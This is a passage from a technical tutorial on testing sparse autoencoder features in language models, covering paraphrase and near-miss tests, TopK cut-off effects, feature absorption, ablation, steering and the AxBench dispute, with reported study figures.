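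On each prompt, the researcher records whether the feature is active and how much ablating it changes a logit difference. A feature that is inactive on a rewording fails both parts of the test, because ablating it changes nothing. The words in the logit difference have to suit the prompt, so a Spanish prompt needs words such as "oftalmólogo" and "oncólogo". Rewording can also shift token positions, so the researcher has to define a position by its role, such as the last token of the prompt, rather than by its number, such as the sixth token.

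Because all eight prompts derive from one sentence, a real test needs many small sets like this, each starting from a different question.

### Has the meaning changed, or the model's answer?

Shortening the showcase prompt to "The person who examines eyes is called an" changes its meaning. The new description also fits optometrists, who examine eyes but are not physicians, so "optometrist" becomes a correct answer. To catch such changes, the researcher can check that the original and new descriptions fit exactly the same people.

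Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used a check of this kind on a large scale in *PSF-Med*. They collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and had GPT-4 reword them. They kept a rewording only if GPT-5-mini judged that it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray, which left 92,856. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs. GPT-5-mini rejected 93% of the rewordings that used negation. Many of those rejections were correct, since "Is there fluid?" and "Can fluid be ruled out?" should get opposite answers.

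Two judges can agree about a rewording and both be wrong. The paper's example pairs reword "pneumothorax" as "a collapsed lung" and "atelectasis" as "lung collapse". In a pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space around the lung, while in atelectasis part of the lung itself has lost its air. A model that changes its answer when "lung collapse" replaces "atelectasis" may therefore be reacting to a real ambiguity. Someone who knows the subject should read at least a sample of the rewordings. A similarity score between the two sentences can't replace this check, because near misses are similar to the original by design.

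The researcher also has to run the model on every rewording without any intervention. If the model answers "optometrist" to a sound paraphrase, the exclusion rule removes that prompt. The researcher should report how many prompts were excluded, because the test then covers only wordings on which the model still answers correctly, which can be a much narrower range than all wordings.

How often a model's answer changes depends on the kind of rewording. In the models that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, replacing a term with a synonym changed the answer 6% to 8% of the time, and rearranging the sentence changed it 10% to 15% of the time. Rewording a question about whether something is present ("Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?") changed it 25% to 35% of the time. A test set of only synonym replacements is therefore easy. The number of rewordings also matters. For Google's medical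 model MedGemma 4B, 12.4% of questions had at least one changed answer with three rewordings, and 18.2% did with five.

### How often do features miss similar text?

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten strongest activations they could find. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts similar to these passages. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

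Leaving out the label removes an ambiguity about why a feature fails to activate. If a feature labelled "medicine" does not activate on a text about surgery, the problem could be the feature or the label. In early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often when the writing model also saw the label, apparently because some labels were too general.

In a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had labels that predicted their activations accurately. All but 82 (6%) of these activated on more than half of the new texts, but 23 (just under 2%) activated on no more than a fifth. People then compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original passages, without knowing which texts had failed, and rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the originals. Real activating passages, mixed in as a control,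 got that rating 83% of the time, so flaws in the new texts probably don't explain most of the failures.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity. If the results are independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% scores 50% or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 are probably better than they look. But the way features were chosen tends to make the dictionary as a whole look more sensitive than it is. Tian and colleagues kept only features that activated at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded to nearly all of their passages after shortening. These rules removed 79% of the features sampled from this dictionary, including very rare features and those that need a long context.

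Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs the team compared. A larger dictionary might put coffee and coffins in separate features, but on average those features would miss more of the text they should activate on.

### Falling below the cut-off

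A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ features with the highest scores, so a rewording can turn a feature off without changing its score. This happens when the feature ranks near the bottom of the top $k$ and the rewording raises a few lower-ranked features above it.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short web texts, checked the meaning by hand, and measured how often a feature active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. Features that were active at least half the time nearly always stayed active. Features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, which the team calls rare, did so less often. To find out whether dictionary size or $k$ mattered, the team trained dictionaries of three sizes with three values of $k$.

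| Features kept ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a very close cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The cut-off counts as very close when the scores of the last feature kept and the first one left out differ by less than 0.01. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9%.

Features are more likely to drop out of the top $k$ when $k$ is larger, probably because scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so many features near the cut-off have nearly equal scores. The features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1% of the time.

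In one example, "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" was paraphrased as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". With $k = 128$, one feature ranked 128th on the original, the last place within the cut-off, and 155th on the paraphrase. In another example, about ad blockers, a feature fell from 128th to 134th. Both features dropped out of the top 128, but they did not necessarily go from active to inactive. The SAE also sets negative scores to zero, and many features in the last places had negative scores, so some of these features may never have been active.

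Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose a repair that adds a penalty during training:

$$L_{rank} = \lambda\,E_i\left[\gamma - \left(a_i(x') - B(x')\right)\right]_+$$

Here $i$ runs over the features active on the original text, $a_i(x')$ is the score of feature $i$ on the paraphrase, and $B(x')$ is a kind of average of the scores just below the cut-off. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero, so a feature is penalised unless its score on the paraphrase exceeds $B(x')$ by at least $\gamma$.

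The repair raised the sensitivity of rare features from 58.5% to 70.7% on the texts used to choose the settings, and from 46.7% to 55.5% on 856 new texts. The gain fell from 12.3 points to 8.8, as expected when the setting is chosen as the best of 16. The repair barely worsened reconstruction. In Gemma 2 9B, however, where the cut-off was less crowded, it did not help.

The repair looks weaker still in the equivalent of a near-miss test, in which the team compared each text with a paraphrase of a different text. The repair raised the share of active features that carried over to the true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share that carried over to the wrong paraphrase. The gap between the two shares, which corresponds to $s - q$, rose only from 0.238 to 0.248. Much of the gain may come from features becoming active more readily on any text.

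An SAE is ordinarily run on single tokens, which this one had learned to reconstruct, but the team ran it on the average of all the token vectors in a text. Averaging could itself push many features close to the cut-off. The word "rare" can also mislead, because the reported averages exclude features active less than 0.5% of the time, which made up nearly three quarters of the working features. The physician feature in Llama 3.1 8B, active on 0.007% of tokens, would have been excluded.

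The results also seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased and rose when more features were active at once. But most of their evidence on size comes from SAEs in which each feature has its own threshold, so one feature can't displace another. They also used new texts on the same theme instead of paraphrases, and averaged over a different range of features, so neither study refutes the other. Someone testing a single TopK feature can look up its rank on the showcase prompt. An eye feature that ranks 120th out of 128 there will probably fail to activate on some rewordings, whatever it represents.

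### When a narrower feature takes over

Even a feature with a high score can fail to activate where it should if the dictionary contains a more specific feature. Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption" in 2024. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that doesn't activate on algebra because an algebra feature activates instead.

The penalty on active features explains why training would produce this. Suppose the model represents an ordinary physician with a vector $\mathbf{p}$ and an ophthalmologist with $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{o}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ have length one and are at right angles. A dictionary with one feature for $\mathbf{p}$ and one for $\mathbf{o}$ must use both to reconstruct an ophthalmologist, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second feature points along $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{o}$ instead, that feature alone is enough, and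 the penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors perfectly, so the second has the lower training loss.

The physician feature then has to stay silent on ophthalmologists, and a simple encoder can achieve this:

$$f_{physician}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left((\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{o})\cdot\mathbf{x}\right)$$

For an ordinary physician this gives 1, and for an ophthalmologist it gives $1 - 1 = 0$. The physician feature therefore responds to surgeons, cardiologists and family doctors but not to ophthalmologists. Its strongest examples would all fit the label, so reading them would not reveal the gap.

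The physician feature in the running example was active on the showcase prompt, so no narrower feature had fully replaced it there. A rewording that points more directly to eye surgery might activate an ophthalmologist feature in place of the physician feature, without changing the model's answer.

The researcher can often tell absorption from TopK drop-out from the scores. In drop-out, the feature's score is just below the cut-off. In absorption, the score falls much further, and another feature becomes active whose direction has a large component along the physician direction. If ablating this other feature now has the effect that ablating the physician feature had before, the other feature has taken over that effect. In both cases the model may still represent physicians well, but the claim about that particular feature fails for that wording.

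Absorption could plausibly explain part of the decline in sensitivity with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary has room for more narrow features. The sensitivity measurements alone don't establish this.

### The text around the question

The tests described so far reworded the question itself. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, also changed the text around it. They took 1,000 short prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater," and altered each in six ways. They then examined the features in 27 SAEs for eight models, comparing them on the last token of a phrase that every version of the prompt contained.

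| Change | Example | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 38% |
| Distracting context | An instruction to ignore a note about bicycles comes first | 36% |
| Instruction wrapper | "Restate and answer this same request:" comes first | 39% |
| Format wrapper | "Prompt:" comes first | 38% |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 69% |
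| Word substitution | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 78% |

The overlap is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one, averaged over all prompts and SAEs. In all 27 SAEs, added context and wrappers also produced larger feature changes, on average, than the two local edits.

The size of these changes does not match how much the meaning changes. Replacing Maya with Olivia changes who bought the tickets, yet substitutions of this kind changed the active features least. Adding a wrapper such as "Prompt:" replaced about half of the active features, even though the request stayed the same. This may be partly because a wrapper or an extra sentence adds several tokens, while a substitution leaves nearly all of the tokens unchanged.

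Some of the shifts were predictable. Each type of change came in five varieties, with three versions of each. Mei and Ma selected features whose activation changed a lot, and in the same direction, in at least four of the five varieties. On held-out versions, the activation of these features moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for features drawn at random from the same pool of candidates. When they held out a whole variety, the figure was 89.4% under a strict selection rule and 84.8% under a looser one.

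Since they selected the features for consistency, these figures are weak evidence about a typical feature. The figures do show that a format can consistently push a feature in the same direction. If the eye feature is one of those, ten rewordings in the same format all share the same shift. The researcher should therefore vary the format as well as the question, and include the format in which people will use the model.

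Shifts like these can affect safety tools. Mei and Ma trained two classifiers on SAE features to recognise harmful requests, and the six changes altered 4% to 10% of their classifications. Restoring the selected features, usually about 20 of them, to their original values corrected about 72% of the classifiers' errors on the altered prompts. This changed only the classifiers' inputs, so it does not show what the features do inside the language model.

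### A feature that responds to the wording

Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for features that might explain why MedGemma 4B changes its answer when a question is reworded. In 158 such cases, they compared the activations of layer 17 features on the two wordings. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. Its activation was 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for "Can you see X?"

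Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this feature with both halves of a paraphrase test. The casual question "Any evidence of X here?" keeps the word "evidence", but the feature's activation was only 68. The activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?", which is formal but lacks the word. The feature therefore seems to respond to formal phrasing. They propose that it makes the model more cautious, so that it answers "no" to formal questions more often.

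To test the cause, they removed the change in the feature from the activations on the reworded question:

$$\mathbf{x}_{patched} = \mathbf{x}_{para} - \left(f_{para} - f_{orig}\right)\mathbf{d}$$

On average, this undid 45% of the shift in the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". It restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases.

The 45% may be too high because they chose the feature using the same 158 cases. As a control, they repeated the procedure on 158 questions whose answers had not changed, and the scores moved by only 0.03 logits. But if the feature hardly changed in those cases, the procedure removed hardly anything, and we can learn little from the control. Their explanation also doesn't fit every case. In one of their examples, the casual question about atelectasis got "no" and the formal one got "yes".

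Better evidence comes from setting feature 3818 to zero on much larger sets of questions. The share of questions whose answer changed when paraphrased fell from 15.6% to 10.8% on X-rays from the Boston hospital that supplied the 158 cases, and from 42.4% to 33.8% on X-rays from a hospital in Spain. Accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively. Zeroing a random feature of similar strength had no effect. Zeroing each of four other features with large changes reduced the share by at least 18%, so feature 3818 is one of several contributors.

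A feature like this could make a paraphrase test of the eye feature fail. If formal wording changes the model's answer through some other route, the effect of ablating the eye feature may also change, even though the eye feature still responds to the same thing. This is another reason to record the unmodified model's answer and scores for every rewording.

### Near misses that expose a broad label

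A model can also be consistent because it ignores the input. Rewording changed MedGemma 27B's answer on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, about half the rate of the 4B model. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Part of the 27B model's stability came from relying less on the image, yet it would have ranked as the more reliable model on a rewording test alone.

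A person chose the near misses in the eye-doctor set by deciding what the feature should ignore. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead use near misses to test a feature's label. They argue that automatically written labels tend to be too broad, and they use a similarity measure to find "close negative sentences", which are better at proving such labels wrong.

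Random sentences rarely reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to eye diseases but is labelled "eyes". A random sentence rarely mentions eyes, so the label correctly predicts that the feature will be inactive. "She closed her eyes and fell asleep" is a better test because it is much closer to the sentences that activate the feature. The label now predicts activation, but the feature is still inactive, which shows that "eyes" is too broad. The scoring of GPT-4's labels for neurons had the same weakness as tests on random sentences.

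The two kinds of near miss reveal different problems. If the feature is active on the skin-doctor prompt, it lacks specificity. If it is inactive on the sentence about falling asleep, it may be specific but have the wrong label. The researcher can then narrow the label to "eye diseases", but has to test the new label on sentences that weren't used to revise it.

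## Does the feature cause the effect or only accompany it?

A feature can be active on every rewording of a question and inactive on every near miss, yet contribute nothing to the answer. For example, a prompt that mentions eyes activates the eye feature and also leads the model to answer "ophthalmologist". The feature and the answer would occur together just as reliably if the model reached the answer by a route that bypassed the feature. Only an intervention can show whether the feature contributes to the answer, and the usual interventions, ablation and steering, can both give misleading results.

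### Activity without influence

The attribution formula given earlier multiplies a feature's activation by the slope of the logit difference along the feature's direction. Recording activations on rewordings measures only the activation, and the slope can still be zero. Later layers may not use that direction. The feature may raise the logits of "ophthalmologist" and "oncologist" equally, which leaves their difference unchanged. Or the feature may be active at a token that no longer matters, because attention has already copied the relevant information from it.

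Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that activations and answers on ordinary prompts do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Their argument compares two models that agree on everything the researcher has seen. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be the score that the first model gives an answer when its activations are $\mathbf{x}$, and let $\mathbf{x}_1$ be the activations on one observed prompt. Pick a direction $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ at right angles to all the differences between observed activations. The second model computes

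$$G(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_1)$$

The extra term is zero on every observed prompt, so the two models give identical scores there. But if an intervention adds a vector $\mathbf{u}$ to the activations, its effects on the two models differ by $\boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot\mathbf{u}$, which can have any size and either sign unless $\mathbf{u}$ is a combination of the observed differences. The differences between eleven prompts' activations span at most ten dimensions, while activation vectors have thousands. In the small groups of prompts that Guo and co-authors analysed, nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the observed span. A researcher who has the model can get the missing information by computing the slope or running the intervention.

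In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the edit was only a quarter of the size, so that feature had been suppressing the answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so their overall results are better evidence. Across four combinations of model and SAE, predictions based on the slope got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on association were right in only 17% to 35%. That is worse than guessing, probably because the association method read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature active only on earlier ones. Features selected by slope also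 had larger average ablation effects on held-out prompts.

### Ablation and backup routes

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for the effect on a given prompt, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, both have an activation of 3 on the showcase prompt, and together they raise the score of "ophthalmologist" by the larger of their activations. Ablating $a$ changes nothing, even though $a$ alone could produce the whole increase. If the increase instead equals the smaller activation, ablating $a$ removes all of it, but steering $a$ on a prompt where $b$ is inactive does nothing. Interventions on both features at once, the subject of the next section, can distinguish these cases.

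Language models have backup routes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after ablating one layer of attention heads (the parts that copy information between tokens), a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this result to single heads and ordinary text. The repair occurred in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect, noisy and much stronger for some heads than for others. Ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant, and the size of the error is hard to predict.

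Some of this repair happens without a backup component. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda attribute it partly to normalisation, in which the model rescales its activation vector to a standard size. If two components are equal in size and at right angles to each other, removing one makes the other 41% larger after rescaling. When the remaining component also pushes the output towards the right answer, its growth hides part of the ablation's effect.

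*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of the apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the ablation. Suppose a feature adds 3 logits to an answer and, whenever it is active, triggers another component that subtracts 1. Ablating the feature removes both contributions, so the score falls by 2. Someone who expected a fall of 3 would mistake the 1-logit difference for repair, although nothing new has switched on. The fall of 2 correctly measures the effect of removing the feature, while the 3 logits are its direct contribution.

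The value that replaces the feature's activation also matters. If a feature has an activation of 10 on the showcase prompt and averages 9 across ordinary text, setting it to zero lowers it by 10, while setting it to its average lowers it by only 1. For a feature that is nearly always inactive, the average is close to zero, so the choice hardly matters. A researcher has to fix the replacement value on the selection set, like any other choice.

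These self-repair experiments removed attention heads or whole layers, and SAE features may behave differently. But dictionaries often contain closely related features, such as the five coffee features in one layer of Llama, and any of them could compensate if another is removed. If ablating the eye feature has no effect, the researcher can compare the other features' attributions before and after. If another feature's attribution rises, that suggests it is compensating. If none of them change, the eye feature probably contributed little.

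### Steering and unnatural strengths

The best steering test for the eye feature uses a prompt on which the feature is normally inactive, such as "The doctor who examines glands and treats diabetes is called an". The researcher holds the feature at its usual activation on eye questions and checks whether "ophthalmologist" becomes more likely relative to "endocrinologist". The physician feature is already active on this prompt, so the test shows whether adding the eye feature is enough to cause that shift in the setting the claim describes.

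Many demonstrations use much higher strengths, such as ten times the feature's maximum activation in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Activations that large never occur in ordinary use, so the later layers weren't trained to process them. Success at that strength shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that it does so without steering.

A steering test can also show no effect when the feature does cause one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which steering had a measured effect of exactly 0.0. The matched feature pointed the opposite way from the true one, so steering pushed the output below zero and a ReLU set it to zero. If the researchers had reported that result, they would have dismissed a working feature because of a sign error. Testing both signs avoids this mistake and takes only one more run.

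### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that track the input from features that shape the output. It starts with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most directly promotes, labelled $\ell$. Neuronpedia shows a similar list for each feature.

The input score measures how far the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens it promotes. They take between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and collect the most active token in each. If $T$ is that collection, then

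$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score comes from an intervention. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the activation of the most active feature there to the feature they are testing. They then find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

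$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{original}$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost exactly 1, so the output score is roughly the increase in that token's probability.

A feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82, because it is active on "primary" and its direction promotes variants of "primary", but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect on the sentence "She saw a", and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature from layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

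Few of the 6,800 features they sampled from two Gemma models scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. A feature with a low output score can still have an effect. The "primary" feature did, since the model continued as if it had just read that word. A feature in the middle layers could have a large effect through later features without directly promoting any word. The eye feature might well be of this kind, and the gland prompt would test it more fairly than "In my experience,".

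To test whether the output score helps choose features for steering, they discarded low-scoring features and counted how often steered text contained tokens from $\ell$. With the strictest filter, the average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. This result is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes tokens from $\ell$, but it does show that the effect carries over from one neutral prompt to 50 others.

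Their second test used AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model judges the steered text. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered features with the scores published by the benchmark's creators. Their own run scored higher than the published scores even without the filter.

| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | Published SAE score | Their run, no filter | Their run, output score at least 0.1 |
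|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Compared with the paper's own run without the filter, filtering raised the average score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filtered averages cover only the features that passed, so concepts whose features failed the filter dropped out of the score. The filter is good at predicting which features will steer well, but it does not supply a working feature for every concept.

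### Reading a personality score

An informal 2026 forum post by one researcher describes features that track an instruction but have little effect on whether the model follows it. The researcher had fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on system prompts containing numerical personality scores, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. Some SAE features correlated with the supplied score at around 0.9, but steering them barely changed the personality of the model's answers. Steering with a direction built by contrasting anxious with calm text did change it. None of the 32 features that contributed most to that direction were among those that tracked the score.

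The natural interpretation is that the model reads the number with one group of features and expresses the personality with another. However, in a later check of 90 answers, the supplied neuroticism score had almost no correlation with the neuroticism of the answers (−0.015). If the number hardly affected the model's behaviour there, we wouldn't expect the features that read it to have much effect either. The two groups also weren't always separate, since 13 of the top 32 features overlapped for refusals of harmful requests. The post is one person's unreviewed work, mostly on a single fine-tuned model, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

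### When a label fits the activations but not the effect

Researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, call this a single cell of a larger grid. The grid's columns are positive and negative strengths, and its rows are the feature alone, several features together, and random directions.

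Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The texts that activated it most were disclaimers like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times at each strength, meaning the length of the vector they added. The model's activation vectors had an average length of about 1,577.

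| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer, which suggests that it does not simply produce them. At +500 the model instead tended to write in the voice of a philosopher, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is active in ordinary text, not what the feature does.

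The evidence for this is mixed. At a steering strength of +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most of the philosophical answers were therefore partly broken text. A correctly labelled feature might also produce nonsense at that strength.

They found a cleaner case in Gemma 2 2B. Pushing a similar feature to −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as normal. Suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, so that half of the result supports the label. The "we" voice didn't simply replace the disclaimers, because every answer that still had a disclaimer also used the "we" voice. Surprisingly, suppression had a consistent second effect that nobody could have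 predicted from the label.

They don't estimate how common such features are. They screened 50 features in Qwen using a rule fixed in advance, found one candidate, and rejected it on inspection. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature itself, so the screen is weak evidence either way. They based the labels on their own prompts, and a wider collection of text might have revealed the philosophical voice before any steering. The mismatch between label and effect is still more striking in Anthropic's feature for unsafe code, which suppressed a search for credentials when amplified.

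### The dispute over AxBench

How well SAE features steer models became a public dispute in 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested about a dozen ways of making Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

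$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. An answer that mentions eyes in every sentence but ignores the user's question therefore scores zero.

The team used the same concepts to test how well methods distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

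| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in averages is the model's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. It beat the SAE features on both measures, and prompting steered far better than either. But the linear probe, also a simple baseline, steered worse than the SAE features.

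The two SAE rows matter most for choosing features. Replacing each labelled feature with the best detector among all the features improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering at all. The contrast between detection and steering is even sharper for the probe. These results are much stronger evidence than the "primary" feature that detecting a concept and producing it are different abilities, because they are averages over 500 concepts per layer.

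Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAEs' poor results on Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. This puts SAEs at a disadvantage because a feature for "coff" might be labelled "references to coffee" and fail when the benchmark tests it on a concept it never represented, while the other methods learn directly from texts about coffee.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied by discarding those labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags by how well each feature's activity predicted the tag, and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.001.

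| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Neuronpedia labels | Forum tags on at least 50 posts |
| Data for choosing features | The label, or 144 generated texts per concept | Human-written posts and their tags |
| Features tested | One for every concept | The 50 best matches between features and tags |
| Layers of the 9B model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Test instructions | 10 per concept, half used to choose the strength | 20 per feature, with cross-validation to choose the strength |
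| SAE steering score | 0.191 and 0.140 | Close to the LoRA scores in AxBench (0.602 and 0.580) for several forums |

Their features did much better than AxBench's but worse than prompting. They tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums to check whether the settings generalised.

The comparison with LoRA is loose, because nobody ran LoRA on the forum tags. Prompting scored higher on those tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts and that LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between prompting and SAEs in the concept score mostly closed, so easier labels can't be the whole explanation. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, not one strength for all features as Jørgensen and Hansen say, so this can't explain the improvement.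 Both studies use a language model as judge, and Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that contained the topic but received a concept score of zero.

Most surprisingly, removing the output score from Jørgensen and Hansen's selection changed little. Features chosen only for how well they detect a tag still steered well, which seems to contradict AxBench. This may be because AxBench required a feature for every concept, even when the dictionary had no good one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. The two studies also measured detection differently. AxBench used a feature's highest activation anywhere in a text, so a feature that responds to one word can score well. Jørgensen and Hansen used the share of tokens on which the feature is active, which favours features that stay on throughout a post about baseball. Such features seem better suited to steering a whole answer.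 No experiment has yet run both selection methods on the same concepts, so this explanation is a guess.

AxBench measures what happens when someone picks a feature because its label matches the concept they want, while Jørgensen and Hansen measure how well the best-matched features work. Someone who shows a successful steering example has usually done something closer to picking a best-matched feature, but readers tend to take the example as evidence about features picked by label. The eye feature may be one that works well, but its label gives little reason to expect this.

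Two other results suggest that the link between labels and steering is weak. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts down into SAE features. The matching concept feature was among the top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time. Bad labels could explain some of these failures, but a direction can evidently steer towards a concept without being made up of features labelled with it.

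### Controls for an intervention

Suppose ablating the eye feature lowers the score of "ophthalmologist" relative to "oncologist" by 0.5 logits on held-out prompts. To show that this is specific to the eye feature, the researcher repeats the ablation with matched random controls. These have to be active on the same prompts, at the same layer and position, with similar strength. A feature drawn from the whole dictionary would nearly always be silent, and ablating a silent feature changes nothing. If $b$ of $m$ random features have an effect at least as large as the eye feature's, the chance of its ranking so high by luck is

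$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

The test therefore needs at least 19 random features to reach the usual 5% threshold, and 99 would allow a much clearer result. This assumes that the researcher chose the eye feature using other prompts. If the choice and the test share prompts, each control needs its own search, as described earlier.

The controls for steering are random directions of the same length as the feature's, and these can also do damage. In the Qwen experiments, random directions at the highest strengths cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. In Llama 3.1 8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a feature associated with descriptions of AI capabilities while the model wrote recipes and explained car engines. The variety of its vocabulary fell to 27% of normal, compared with 90% for random directions of the same length. The damage therefore depended on the feature's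 direction as well as the size of the change.

The researcher also needs to sweep a range of strengths on the selection set, including positive and negative values and some that occur in normal use, and then fix one for the held-out test. The invented numbers below show what such a sweep might look like for the eye feature. Strength is a multiple of the feature's usual activation on eye questions, and the effect is how much "ophthalmologist" rises relative to "oncologist".

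| Strength | Effect of the eye feature | Average effect of random directions | Answers changed on unrelated prompts | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 4% | 97% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 31% | 71% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 78% | 35% |

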